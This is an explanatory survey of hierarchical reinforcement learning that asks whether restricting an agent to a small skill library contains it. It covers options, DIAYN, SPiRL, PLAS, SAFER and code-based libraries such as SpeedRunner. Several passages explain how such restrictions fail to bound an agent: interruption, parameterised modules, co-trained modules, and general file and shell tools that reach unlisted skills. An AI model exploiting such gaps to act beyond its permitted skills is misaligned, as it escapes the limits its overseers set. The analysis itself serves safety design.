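# Restricting a learned AI agent to a small set of reusable skill modules

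## What it means to restrict an agent to skill modules

Restricting an AI agent to skill modules means removing its smallest actions and leaving it a short list of ready-made routines. An agent is a program that acts repeatedly in an environment, such as a robot in a house or a language model operating a computer. It ordinarily acts in small steps, one click or motor command at a time. Many designers add larger routines, such as opening a door or filing an invoice, while keeping the small steps available. A few remove the small steps, so the agent can act only by calling a routine from the list. Most of them do this because the agent then learns faster or costs less to run. Some also hope that an agent limited to a few known routines will be easier to control, but far fewer experiments address this.

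### The agent loop

In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, a program called the agent learns from a numerical score called the reward. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which the designer has arranged to be high when things go well, and the loop repeats. A *primitive action* is the smallest action the environment accepts.

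A household robot with wheels and one arm might, for example, have to bring a cup from the kitchen to a desk in the study. Its primitive actions are single motor commands, such as turning the left wheel slightly or closing the gripper by a millimetre. It receives a reward of 1 when the cup reaches the desk and 0 at every other step. One trip may need several thousand commands, so a robot that tries commands at random will almost never complete a trip and will almost never receive a reward to learn from.

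A *policy* is the rule by which the agent acts. Formally, it gives the probability of each available action in each state, and learning consists in adjusting it to collect more reward. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, measure a policy π by its value from a state s:

V^π(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

This is the total reward the agent can expect from s onwards, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. V*(s) is the highest value any policy over primitive actions can reach from s.

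### One call, from start to finish

A *skill module* is a reusable routine or learned policy that issues many primitive actions after a single call. The modules an agent may call make up its *skill library*, and the part of the agent that chooses what to do next is its *controller*. The formal model of a module is the *option*, which Sutton and colleagues define by three parts:

- an initiation set, meaning the states in which the option may start;
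- an internal policy, which picks the primitive actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition, which gives for each state the probability that the option stops there.

"Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs" gives the example of an option for opening a door. The option can start only where there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops once the door is open.

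Suppose the robot is in the corridor, facing the closed kitchen door. The controller observes this state. The module open-the-door is available because there is a door, but pick-up-the-cup is unavailable because no cup is within reach. The controller calls open-the-door and makes no further decisions until the module ends. The module's internal policy reads the state and issues one motor command. The arm moves, and the termination condition gives the probability of stopping in the new state. If the module does not stop, its policy issues the next command. After perhaps three hundred commands, the door is open and the module ends. Control returns to the controller, which observes the new state and calls go-to-the-kitchen. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) describes the same handover and return, and *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues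 (2025), calls it "call-and-return".

The controller makes one decision to cover three hundred steps. Sutton and colleagues proved that choosing only among options, and running each to its end, is a semi-Markov decision process, a decision problem in which actions take varying amounts of time. Standard learning methods therefore still work for choosing among options.

Many systems leave out the initiation set, although it seems a natural place for a safeguard and could, for example, keep the robot from calling open-the-door on a hot oven. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* and *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026), a study of language-model agents in the dungeon game NetHack, both let every option start in every state. Even in the 1999 paper, the initiation set served mainly to save work, because nobody has to define the internal policy for states in which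 the option can neither start nor continue. Someone who wants a *precondition*, a condition that must hold before the controller may call a module, usually has to add it.

The termination condition matters just as much when something goes wrong. If it depends only on the current state, the module can't time out, and the robot may tug at a locked door forever. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow conditions that depend on everything that has happened since the module was called. Cupiał and colleagues' modules stop when they finish or when something unexpected happens, such as a loss of health.

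Sutton and colleagues showed that the controller can do better by breaking off a module before it ends whenever another choice has a higher value. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, separate two gains from reconsidering at every step. In a small grid world where each step subtracts one point, a controller that had learned to run modules to their end scored −12 on average. The same controller scored −11 when it could choose again at every step, and a controller trained to do so scored −8.

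Interruption therefore raises the score, but it can also weaken the restriction. A controller that can switch modules at any step can join the first half of one module to the second half of another, producing a sequence of motor commands that doesn't belong to any tested module. However, a robot that can't interrupt a module will keep closing a door even when a child's fingers are in the hinge.

### Three kinds of control

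In *primitive-only control*, the robot's controller chooses every motor command itself. In *skill-only control*, it can only call modules. *Mixed control* allows both. Cupiał and colleagues tested all three in NetHack, where skill-only and mixed control both beat primitive-only control.

Klissarov and colleagues use the example of a sticking kitchen door to explain a drawback of abstraction. The door opens only if the robot pushes and jiggles it. A primitive-only robot can in principle learn to jiggle the door, if it ever learns to reach it. A mixed robot calls open-the-door, fails, switches to motor commands for the jiggling, and then returns to its modules. A skill-only robot can retry open-the-door, but it can't get to the cup unless one of its modules includes jiggling.

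Sutton and colleagues supply the notation for this. Let O be the library and V*_O(s) the highest value that a controller can reach from s when it selects only from O. The *value loss* is then

V*(s) − V*_O(s),

which is never negative, because modules consist of primitive actions and cannot do anything that primitive actions could not. Under mixed control the loss is zero, since every primitive action is still on offer.

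Their test used a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. The agent could step up, down, left or right, and each step had a one-in-three chance of going in the wrong direction. Eight options each led from anywhere in a room to one of its two hallways. With the goal in a hallway, planning with these options alone found a complete and optimal policy after two rounds of calculation, by which time planning with single steps had covered only the area near the goal. With the goal in the middle of a room, the eight options could never fully solve the task, because none of them leads there. The best that a skill-only agent could learn was to run from hallway to hallway and occasionally reach the goal by accident. The library therefore limited where the controller could aim, but the agent still sometimes ended up elsewhere.

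Of the two kinds of control that use modules, only skill-only control restricts the agent. A robot that keeps its motor commands loses nothing when modules are added. Its best achievable score stays the same, but it can do more in practice, because it can now carry out a long behaviour in one decision and so find behaviours during training that it would hardly ever have found step by step. The presence of a skill library therefore doesn't show whether an agent is restricted, and nor do the usual definitions. Klissarov and colleagues, for example, define the high-level policy, their term for the controller's rule, so that it can choose among both options and primitive actions.

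Allowing a controller to call only the modules on a list can restrict it less than it seems to. In the 1999 framework, a primitive action counts as an option that lasts one step, so a library with one such option for every motor command restricts nothing. Cupiał and colleagues built their software this way, with single game commands passing through the same machinery as the longer modules and a setting that determines which of them the controller gets. A module with a free argument, such as move-gripper-to with any three coordinates, gives the controller close to the same freedom as the motor commands. Many methods also train the controller and modules together on the same task. If a module keeps learning from the task's reward, its behaviour may change to whatever earns more reward, even though its name on the list stays the same.

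The restriction also does not apply inside the modules, which still issue primitive actions. A skill-only robot can do anything its modules can do, including their worst behavior, in any order the controller can arrange.

### Other things called "skills"

Language-model products have made the word "skill" ambiguous. In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, Li (2026) surveys 124 papers, 103 of them from 2026, and finds the word used for six things: executable code, lessons in plain language, instruction packages built around a file named SKILL.md, trained add-ons to a model's weights, stored records of past runs, and bare labels for a capability. A machine cannot execute plain-language lessons, stored records or labels, and it can execute an instruction package only if the package comes with code or a connection to a tool.

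The packages matter most here because they are what many users now mean by a skill. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code describes skills as folders that contain a SKILL.md file and that the model can load by itself when they seem relevant. The file gives the model advice, like a note taped to the kitchen door in the robot's house with the instruction to lift the handle while pushing. The robot may well open the door better after reading the note, but it can still use all of its motor commands.

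A developer who builds on Anthropic's software can list the skills an agent may use, and the tool that loads skills will not load any others. This does not confine the agent, because the other skills' files stay on disk, where Anthropic notes that the agent can still reach them with its general tools for reading files and running shell commands. Those tools are the nearest thing such an agent has to primitive actions, and limiting them requires a permission list. Cupiał and colleagues make the same distinction by defining a skill as a policy that acts in the controller's environment, which separates it from markdown files and tools.

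Executable modules can be *learned* or *derived*. A learned module is a trained policy, typically a neural network that practised a task such as opening a door until it succeeded. A derived module is code that a system extracts from past runs or that a language model writes. Li cites Voyager, an early system that stored its skills as code, and ASI, which stores short programs and checks each by running it. People also write modules by hand, as in the NetHack library. The formal definition treats learned and derived modules alike, but the difference matters to someone who has to vouch for a module. An engineer can read the code of a derived door-opening module to see which motor commands it contains, but she can only check a learned one by trying it on doors. Li's comparison of methods likewise marks code as open to inspection, while the only check it lists for trained add-ons is a probe of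 their behaviour. Readable code can still be wrong, and a program that chooses its commands from camera images may be nearly as hard to predict as a network.

### Two origins and two motives

*Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines* (Parr and Russell, 1997) proposed that an agent run a partly written program while it learns. The program consists of machines with four types of state. An action state performs a primitive action, a call state starts another machine as a subroutine, a stop state returns control to the caller, and a choice state leaves a decision for the agent to learn. In the simplest example, a machine repeatedly chooses "right" or "down", so an agent that runs it cannot go up or left, even if there is reward in that direction. Parr and Russell acknowledge that learning therefore converges on the best policy the program permits, which may not be the best policy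 overall.

The options framework, introduced in 1999, treated primitive actions and longer routines as the same kind of thing, and researchers have usually given agents the routines in addition to primitive actions. Sutton and colleagues also considered restricted sets of options, mainly as a way to find a rough plan quickly. Current work on skill-only agents is closer to the 1997 approach in this respect. Cupiał and colleagues consider their study closest to Parr and Russell's because people supply the modules in advance in both.

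Yet Parr and Russell wanted their constraint to speed up learning. In a maze of about 3,600 states, their learner needed 270,000 iterations to reach a level that an ordinary learner reached after 9,000,000. They rightly add that the gain reflects the knowledge people had put into the program, so the figure measures only one good program on one maze.

A separate motive is *containment*, which means keeping an agent's possible effects within bounds that do not depend on its intentions. Klissarov and colleagues list the benefits of hierarchy as exploration, assigning credit for results, transfer to new tasks, planning and interpretability, but not containment. Interpretability is the closest of these, because a person can follow "reach the stairs" and then "descend to the first floor" far more easily than a stream of joint forces, and can correct the agent at that level. This helps an overseer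 but does not limit what the agent does between those two steps.

Evidence that skill modules help an agent learn faster is not evidence that they contain it. A learning curve shows how much reward the agent collects on average, whereas containment concerns the worst the agent can do. If a robot has a module, clear-the-desk, that sweeps everything on the desk into a bin, it may learn very quickly to make room for a cup, but it will throw out a passport along with the old newspapers. Conversely, a robot whose only module is stand-still is about as well contained as a robot can be, but it will never fetch anything.

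## Obtaining the modules and keeping the library small

A skill-only agent can do nothing until its library contains modules. People can write them by hand, as they did for NetHack, but each one takes work, so most research looks for ways to generate them automatically. Klissarov and colleagues group these methods by whether they learn from the agent's own experience, a dataset of earlier behaviour, or a foundation model (a large pretrained model such as a language model). The household robot could practise alone in a kitchen, learn from recordings of other robots, or have a language model turn its successful trips into code.

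Every method needs a rule for which behaviour to keep. Practice without a task keeps behaviour that looks different from the rest, compression keeps behaviour that resembles the recordings, and code extraction keeps behaviour that has worked at least once. None of these rules concerns safety, so any of the three methods can add harmful behaviour to a library.

### Practice without a task reward

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, trained modules before giving the agent any task. Their method, DIAYN, starts with a fixed number of labels, one for each module. A single network controls the agent and takes the current label z as an input, so it can behave differently under each label. A second network, the discriminator, receives the state of the environment and estimates which label the agent is acting under. Training repeats four steps:

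1. The program draws a label at random, with every label equally likely.
2. The agent acts under that label for a whole episode.
3. At each step, the discriminator gives a probability for every label, and the agent earns more reward the higher the probability of the true one.
4. The program adjusts the agent to earn more of this reward, and adjusts the discriminator to predict the labels better.

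The reward in a state s is

r = log q(z|s) − log p(z),

where q(z|s) is the discriminator's probability for the true label and p(z) is the chance of drawing that label. With eight modules, p(z) is 1/8. A robot in a state that could equally belong to any module earns nothing, because q is also 1/8. A robot in a state that gives its label away with certainty earns log 8, or about 2.1, at every step it stays there.

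This reward comes from a larger objective, in which S, A and Z stand for the state, the action and the label:

F = I(S;Z) + H[A|S] − I(A;Z|S)

H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable something is. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another.

- I(S;Z) is high when the label determines which states the agent visits, so that an observer could work out the label from the state.
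- H[A|S] is high when the modules, taken together, use a wide variety of actions in each state.
- I(A;Z|S) is high when the actions in a state reveal the label. Because of the minus sign, modules gain nothing by differing in their actions alone. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a robot arm grasping a cup: if the cup doesn't move, an outside observer can't tell how much force the arm applies.

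Rearranging the objective gives H[Z] − H[Z|S] + H[A|S,Z]. H[Z] is largest when the labels are equally likely, and H[Z|S] is small when the label is easy to infer from S. The last term rewards each module for acting as randomly as it can. A module that acts randomly stays recognisable only if it operates well away from the others, so this term pushes the modules apart.

In simulation, a two-legged runner learned to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over. A four-legged one learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, but none of its modules walked in a straight line. Eysenbach and colleagues then trained controllers to choose among the modules, running each one for 10 steps when jumping hurdles and for 100 steps when walking between waypoints. These controllers beat several learners that had only primitive actions.

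The falling module got into the library because DIAYN rewards modules for being recognisable, and a fall is easy to recognise. Two modules can also differ only in ways that don't matter. One kitchen module might leave the cup on the left half of the counter and another on the right half, which is enough for the discriminator to tell them apart. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add randomness partly to counter it.

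Dangerous behaviour can earn a very high reward. If only one module breaks the cup by dropping it, the broken cup identifies that module for the rest of the episode, so the robot collects close to the maximum reward at every remaining step. Until the cup cracks, the objective does not favour a gentle grip over a crushing one, and after that the crushing grip may earn more. A robot trained this way therefore needs to practise where it can do no harm, and its modules still need checking when it leaves.

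*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which still explains practice without reward in DIAYN's terms, points out another weakness of the method, which is that it discourages two modules from visiting the same state. This is a problem when there are two good ways to reach one place. A robot might reach the desk through the corridor or the garden, but at the desk the discriminator can't tell which route it took, so the reward there falls. Some overlap can remain, because an agent will cross a shared hallway to reach distinctive states beyond it.

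*Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024) shows that mutual information can give two sets of modules the same score even when one explores far more of the environment. Once the discriminator is certain of a module's label, exploring further does not increase the discriminator's part of the reward. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves more generally that modules learned by maximizing mutual information do not include every policy that could be optimal for some task.

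*Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (2019) may offer the most useful variant for someone who has to vouch for the modules. It maximises I(s′;z|s), the information that a module's label z gives about the next state s′ when the current state s is known. This equals H(s′|s) − H(s′|s,z), so the modules should produce varied outcomes as a set, while each one's outcomes stay predictable. A predictable module is easier to test, but the outcome may still be a bad one, such as dropping the cup.

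People can also influence which modules are learned and which are kept. Eysenbach and colleagues gave the discriminator only the position of the four-legged runner's centre of mass, so that modules had to differ in where they went, and this improved the results on the waypoint task. They also suggest that people could select among the finished modules. This is practical with a fixed number of labels, since an engineer can watch each module run and delete any that fall over, but the engineer then has to make the judgements about usefulness and safety that were not part of the training.

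### Compressing recorded behaviour

Practice can be slow and destructive, and many organisations already have recordings of robots at work. Pertsch, Lee and Lim (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors*, turned such recordings into modules with a method called SPiRL. One of their datasets holds 400 sequences in which people operated a robot arm by remote control in a simulated kitchen, opening a microwave, for example, or switching on a stove. The recordings need no rewards and no labels saying which task is which. The procedure runs as follows:

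1. The program cuts out windows of H consecutive actions at random points in the recordings.
2. A network called the encoder turns each window into a code z, which here is a list of ten numbers.
3. A second network, the decoder, turns the code back into H actions, and training makes these match the originals.
4. A third network, the skill prior, learns which codes the recordings tend to contain in a given state.
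5. On a new task, the controller chooses a code, the decoder produces H actions, the robot carries them out, and the controller chooses again.

Training the encoder and decoder maximises

E[log p(a|z) − β(log q(z|a) − log p(z))],

where a is a window of actions. The first part rewards the decoder for reproducing the window. The second keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve p(z), so that a code drawn from the curve should decode into something like the recorded behaviour. The number β sets the balance between the two.

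The skill prior turned out to be essential. In a maze task, only SPiRL reached the goal, and choosing codes at random mostly ran the agent into walls. In the kitchen and in a block-stacking task, a controller that had the decoder but no prior did about as well as an agent learning from scratch, or worse. SPiRL trains its controller to maximise

E[Σ r̃ − α D_KL(π(z|s) ‖ p(z|s))],

where r̃ is the reward over H steps, π is the controller's policy, p(z|s) is now the skill prior, and D_KL measures how far the policy strays from it. Straying costs the controller something, but a large enough reward can make it worthwhile. The prior therefore guides the controller without confining it. Pertsch and colleagues suggest that a prior learned from human demonstrations could steer exploration away from dangerous behaviour, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

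SPiRL does not produce a short list either. Its code is ten continuous numbers, and Pertsch and colleagues point out that a continuous code can represent any number of behaviours. Longer windows increase the variety, which slowed learning in their tests. To get a short list, an engineer would have to choose particular codes, fix them, and find out what each one does.

That last step is hard because the windows don't correspond to anything a person would name. *EXTRACT* (2024), which builds on SPiRL, describes SPiRL's skills as randomly sampled action sequences of fixed length. A window might begin halfway through reaching for the door handle and end before the handle turns. The decoder also receives only the code, so once the controller has chosen a code, the actions play out without reference to the current state. Pertsch and colleagues tried giving the decoder the current state and found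 that this made learning less stable. *Robust Policy Learning via Offline Skill Diffusion* (2024) includes a later variant of SPiRL whose decoder receives the current state.

### Why a bounded code keeps actions near the data

*PLAS* (Zhou, Bajracharya and Held, 2020) sets a stricter limit, keeping the controller to actions that its training recordings contain. The controller learns entirely from these recordings, without trying anything out, and relies on estimates of how much reward each action will lead to. The estimate for an unrecorded action can be arbitrarily wrong, and training favours the actions with the highest estimates, including those that are high only by mistake. PLAS encodes single actions, so its codes are not skill modules in the full sense, but the same reasoning applies to longer sequences.

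PLAS achieves this with an encoder and decoder that both receive the current state. Training arranges the codes for recorded actions along a standard bell curve, with most of them close to zero. The controller then chooses a code, but its output layer can't produce any number below −2 or above 2, a range that covers about 95% of the curve. Within that range, the decoder has had plenty of practice at turning codes into recorded actions. Far outside it, the decoder has had almost none, and its output could be anything. In symbols, the model's probability for an action is

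p(a|s) = ∫ p(a|s,z) p(z|s) dz,

so a code that is likely under p(z|s) should, on average, decode into an action that is likely in the recordings.

Earlier methods penalized straying, much as SPiRL does. Zhou and colleagues note that one of these methods almost never satisfied its own constraint. A bounded code avoids this problem because the bound is part of the controller's output, so the controller cannot produce a code of 3, however large the reward.

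But the bound applies to the code rather than the action, and Zhou and colleagues say only that the decoded action is "likely" to be close to the data. If the recordings show a robot steering left of a table and right of it, a code between those two may decode into steering straight at it. In a state unlike any in the recordings, there are no recorded actions to stay close to. PLAS also has an optional layer that adds a small correction to the decoded action, so that the action can differ from the data when that improves performance.

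Even a perfect decoder would be only as good as its recordings. Zhou and colleagues want the controller to be free to choose any recorded action, however rare, because the best action may be one that the recorded agent seldom took. This is sensible for performance, but if one operator in a thousand slammed the door, the controller may still be able to slam it. Some of the datasets in their experiments come from agents acting at random, so a controller that stays close to that data will also behave almost randomly.

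### Learning from unsafe examples

Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022) argue in *SAFER* that recording only safe behaviour can make this problem worse. Generative models often handle unfamiliar examples badly and sometimes rate them as more probable than familiar ones, so a model that has never encountered an unsafe action may give it a high probability. They tested this on unsafe robotic grasping actions that they had kept out of training. PARROT, an earlier method that learns only from good examples, rated many of these actions as likely, while SAFER rated far fewer that way.

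SAFER learns from both kinds of example. Each recorded step needs a label saying whether it violated safety, and training maximises

E[log p(a|s,c) − λ log p(a_unsafe|s,c)] − D_KL(q(c|Λ) ‖ p(c)).

The first term makes safe actions more probable, the second makes unsafe ones less probable, and λ sets the weight of the second. The *safety variable* c describes the context, and a network infers it from Λ, a window of recent states. For example, c might represent where a person or a pet is, even if the camera no longer shows them. The last term keeps the inferred c close to a simple starting distribution. The controller then chooses a code at each step, and the decoder combines that code with the state and c to produce an action.

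Whether a movement is safe depends on the context. In Slack and colleagues' example, a robot that is cooking can safely drop a sponge but not a cast-iron pot. Writing a rule for every such case would be very hard, and labelling examples is easier.

On grasping tasks modelled on the game Operation, in which players remove small objects without touching the sides, SAFER succeeded more often than existing methods and committed fewer safety violations. This is direct evidence about safety, which the experiments with DIAYN, SPiRL and PLAS do not provide, but it does not show that SAFER eliminates violations. SAFER's decoder is invertible, meaning that every action it can represent has a code, so unsafe actions remain in the model with a lower probability. The method also depends on the labels. If nobody marked leaving the stove on as unsafe, SAFER is not trained to make it less likely.

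### Code from successful runs

Language models have opened a third route, in which modules are programs. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillAny*, describe it clearly for an agent that operates websites. Suppose the agent has just changed a delivery address by opening the account menu, clicking on the address settings and filling in a form. The system then goes through four steps:

1. *Collect.* Software keeps a record of every page and every click. The agent has no access to the official result, so a language model judges from the record whether the task succeeded.
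2. *Extract.* If the judge says yes, the software slides windows of several lengths along the record. A language model decides whether each window holds a reusable procedure, such as "navigate to the address settings", and writes a function and a short description for those that do.
3. *Check.* The software swaps the new function into the original record in place of the clicks it came from, and runs the rewritten task again.
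4. *Admit.* The function joins the library if the judge still counts the task as a success.

The check follows ASI, the 2025 system that stores short programs. It catches functions that crash or break the task they came from. It can easily miss a function that works only for that one customer's address, because it tests the function in a single situation. It can also miss side effects. A function that saves the address and signs the customer up for a newsletter will pass unless the judge detects the signup. The judge is a language model and can be wrong about the address as well.

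In *WEBXSKILL*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a simpler test, running each function in a test environment and discarding any that fails to run. Passing is weak evidence that a function does the right thing. Even so, they found reliability contributed more to the agent's final accuracy than any other part of the system they studied. The source runs come from synthetic tasks, so the agent doesn't have to learn from the tasks it will later be tested on.

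WEBXSKILL also replaces specific values with parameters, so that a search for "laptop" becomes a search for any text. Modules need parameters to be reusable, and in a shop's search box they are harmless. But parameters also widen what a module can do. If a function deleted one temporary file during a successful run, adding a parameter for the file name lets it delete any file the agent has access to. Replaying the original run would test the function only on the temporary file.

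Both systems use mixed control, since the agent keeps its ordinary clicks and keystrokes.

### SpeedRunner, a library that edits itself

Replaying a run requires an environment that can be reset. A test copy of a website allows this, but an agent that has emailed a customer can't undo that to check its code. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces SpeedRunner, which relies on a careful reading of past runs instead of a replay check.

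SpeedRunner uses two language-model agents. The *actor* attempts tasks, using primitive actions and the functions in the library. After every ten tasks, the *inducer* edits the library by adding, rewriting or deleting functions. The inducer is a coding agent, so it can write small programs to analyze the records of the actor's attempts instead of reading every record in full. These programs can search the records, count how often a function failed and compare results before and after an edit. Each record includes the library version in use and the primitive actions that each function issued, which helps the inducer find functions that fail without reporting an error.

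Huang and colleagues describe one such edit in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. A function for walking to a visible resource kept returning "not found". The inducer counted between 116 and 250 calls to it in each batch of games, and concluded that the function worked but the resource was usually out of sight. It added a second function that searches the surrounding area before reporting failure.

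SpeedRunner's main comparison is with ASI, which only ever adds functions. The difference is clearest in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. In one task, the agent tests whether a substance conducts electricity by wiring it into a circuit with a light bulb, then puts it in one of two boxes depending on the result. ASI's function waits for a fixed time and puts the substance in a box whether or not the bulb has lit, while SpeedRunner's function checks the bulb first. ASI had extracted the actions of a successful run but left out the condition that made them correct, and a replay check on the same run could miss that omission.

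Both systems then trained on 200 electricity tasks and moved to tasks about classifying objects, keeping their libraries. By the end, SpeedRunner had about 40 functions and ASI about 160. Huang and colleagues then retested the systems on the electricity tasks to measure what they had retained. SpeedRunner's success rate had fallen by 3.3 percentage points and its inference cost, the price of running the language model, by 27.1%. ASI's success rate had risen by 4.4 points and its cost by 40.6%. A third system, which kept its lessons as prose notes, lost 5.6 points and cost 6.8% more.

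The cost figures are unsurprising, since an agent with a longer library has more to read before each decision. The changes in success rate are much weaker evidence. With 30 tasks per test and three training runs per system, each system made 90 attempts, so SpeedRunner's loss amounts to three attempts and ASI's gain to four. Huang and colleagues also warn of large variation between runs.

They also removed ASI's replay check so that every system ran under the same conditions. The published version of ASI might well have ended with fewer than 160 functions. In a separate test on the electricity tasks, restoring the check raised ASI's success rate, especially early in training, but did not lower its cost. SpeedRunner still succeeded more often and used about 65% fewer output tokens (the units of text a language model produces).

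SpeedRunner's results may not carry over to a restricted agent, mainly because its actor could always fall back on ScienceWorld's 25 primitive actions. When the tasks changed from electricity to classification, every system at first performed much like an agent with no library. If the inducer deleted the only function that connects a wire, SpeedRunner could still connect wires step by step, though less efficiently, whereas a skill-only agent could not connect them at all.

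Moving decisions into code can also lower performance. SpeedRunner's main results used GPT-5.4-mini, a small model. With the stronger Gemini-3-Flash, it scored significantly lower than the system with prose notes in all three test environments, although it used far fewer tokens. In Crafter, its actor made 94% fewer calls to the language model by the end of training. Huang and colleagues suspect that the functions were too rigid for a game in which a zombie may appear at any moment. An engineer might still accept the lower scores because she can read the code before the agent runs it.

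### Pruning, merging and hiding

Li lists ten operations that systems perform on their skill libraries, including adding, refining, merging, splitting and pruning. Adding is the easiest, and a system that does little else can accumulate many redundant skills. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, Voyager, an early code-based system, had an average of 1,077 functions after training in Crafter. One of its libraries contained 212 nearly identical functions for collecting a single wooden log.

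Cutting such a library down does not necessarily help. Huang and colleagues took a Voyager library of 909 functions and showed the agent only the newest 50, 100, 200, 400 or 800. The agent achieved between 12.4% and 17.4% of the game's goals, compared with 15.3% with the full library and 17.3% with no library. There was no trend with size, and no version clearly beat having no functions. The test covered only one library and 30 games, so small differences mean little, but it suggests that removing the oldest functions doesn't fix a bad library.

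Merging is more promising. SpeedRunner's inducer moved the handling of ambiguous object names, which many ScienceWorld functions needed, into one shared function. The library had 21 functions, compared with 27 for a version of SpeedRunner that couldn't run code to study its records. When Huang and colleagues doubled the number of zombies in Crafter, the inducer added a combat setting to its existing functions for gathering and moving, while Voyager wrote a new function for each kind of encounter. In BabyAI, a small grid world with written instructions, SpeedRunner raised the success rate from roughly 67% to nearly 100% with only about six functions, partly because one of them correctly interprets instructions such as "go to the red box after you pick up the blue ball".

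WEBXSKILL is designed to keep duplicates from entering the library. It compares each candidate with the existing functions, and a language model decides whether to add it, use it to update an existing function, or skip it.

Other systems shorten only the list of functions that the agent sees. In Li and colleagues' SkillAny, the library grows with every successful task, but the agent sees just five functions at each step, chosen to suit the current page and to differ from one another. SpeedRunner marks some functions as private, which hides them from the actor but lets other functions call them. Both measures make choosing easier without removing any of the agent's behaviours, since a function that SkillAny leaves out at one step may be offered at the next, and a private function still runs whenever a public one calls it.

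The number of functions can also mislead because it doesn't show how much each function branches. Programmers measure branching by *cyclomatic complexity*, which counts the independent paths through a function. After training on the electricity tasks alone, ASI had 73 functions with an average complexity of 1.0, so nearly all were fixed sequences of actions. SpeedRunner had about 31, with an average of 8.5. A reviewer would therefore have roughly 260 paths to check in SpeedRunner's library and 73 in ASI's, even though SpeedRunner had fewer than half as many functions. Some of that branching makes the functions behave sensibly, such as looking at the bulb before choosing a box. But merging functions can make a library look smaller while its modules become more capable and harder to review.

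### What each route needs and passes on

| Route | What it needs | Can a person inspect the result? | What the modules inherit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice without a task reward (DIAYN) | A place where the agent can try anything without doing harm, and a fixed number of modules | Only by watching each module run | Any behaviour that is easy to recognise in the practice environment, including falls and breakages |
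| Compression of recordings (SPiRL, PLAS) | Many recordings of states and actions; PLAS also needs rewards | Hardly: the codes have no names, and a person can only try some of them out | The habits and mistakes of whoever or whatever made the recordings |
| Compression with safety labels (SAFER) | Recordings in which every step has a label for safe or unsafe | Hardly, for the same reason | The labellers' judgement, including the hazards they overlooked |
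| Code with a replay check (ASI, SkillAny) | Successful runs, a model to judge them, and an environment that allows a second try | Yes, by reading the code | The accidents of the run it came from, and the judge's errors |
| Code with continual editing (SpeedRunner) | Records and scores from many runs, and a capable coding agent | Yes, but each function has more branches to read | Regularities in past runs, including conditions that never varied |

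## Choosing how many modules to keep, and what a small library costs

However the modules are obtained, keeping fewer of them gives the controller fewer choices to learn and a reviewer fewer modules to check, but the library may then lack a module that a task needs. Value loss measures the resulting drop in performance as the gap between the best score achievable with primitive actions and the best achievable with the library.

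### How a shorter library makes planning easier

Suppose a robot has ten primitive actions and its task takes 12 steps. There are 10^12, or a trillion, possible action sequences. If the robot instead has five modules that each last four steps, it needs only three calls, which leaves 5^3 = 125 plans, few enough for a computer to try them all easily.

Most of this saving comes from the length of the modules. Five one-step modules would allow 5^12 plans, about 244 million, while ten four-step modules would allow only 1,000. A designer who wants easier planning may therefore gain more from making the modules longer than from keeping fewer of them.

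However, the robot may have far more behaviours than its 125 plans. If every module is a *macroaction*, a fixed sequence of primitive actions, 125 plans produce at most 125 sequences. But most modules react to their surroundings. A four-step module could produce any of 10,000 sequences depending on what it encounters, so the 125 plans could in principle produce any of the original trillion sequences in one situation or another. An engineer who tried each plan once would see very little of what the robot might do.

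Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024), in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, consider the extreme case of a single module that solves the task from every solvable state. A library containing only that module would be as short as possible and would hardly restrict the agent.

They also estimate when extra modules are worth having. Their measure of how hard a task is to learn from experience is

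number of available actions × average length of the shortest solution.

For the robot with ten primitive actions, this product is 10 × 12 = 120. With only the five modules, it is 5 × 3 = 15. Under mixed control, which Li and colleagues study, the robot has 15 actions to choose from and needs three steps, which gives 15 × 3 = 45. But if none of the modules suits the task, the robot still needs 12 steps with 15 choices at each, which gives 180, worse than the 120 it would have had without the modules.

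Li and colleagues combined this measure with another for the difficulty of exploration, and tested the combined measure on two grid worlds, a sliding puzzle and a small Rubik's cube, each with 32 different sets of actions. Most of its correlations with the amount of training the agents needed were around 0.7 or higher. Macroactions helped least where solutions had little repeated structure to compress. For some environments, Li and colleagues prove that adding any macroactions makes learning harder. The theory covers environments without randomness in which the only reward comes at the goal.

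An agent can also have too many good modules. In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2020) computed options for the grid of four rooms, all of them close to optimal for one goal. With a single option per room, four learning algorithms all found a near-optimal policy after very little training, because they had nothing to choose between. With more options per room and the same amount of training, they found worse policies, even though every library still allowed a near-optimal one. More training moved the scores back towards the optimum. Randomly chosen options failed even after a million interactions, so keeping the library small doesn't help if it contains the wrong modules.

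### A bound on the value loss

A designer would like to know how small errors in individual calls add up over a whole task. Suppose the controller calls module m in state s, and the agent then acts optimally, with all its primitive actions, once m has ended. Let Q*(s,m) be the value of doing this. The loss from that one call is

V*(s) − Q*(s,m).

Assume that whenever the controller has to decide, at least one module in the library has a loss of at most ε, and that every module runs for at least τ steps unless the task ends first.

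Consider a controller that always calls such a module, and let L be its largest total loss from any decision point. This loss has two parts:

1. The current call loses at most ε.
2. The later calls lose at most L between them, but they begin at least τ steps from now, so discounting shrinks this part to at most γ^τ L.

Therefore L ≤ ε + γ^τ L, which rearranges to

L ≤ ε / (1 − γ^τ).

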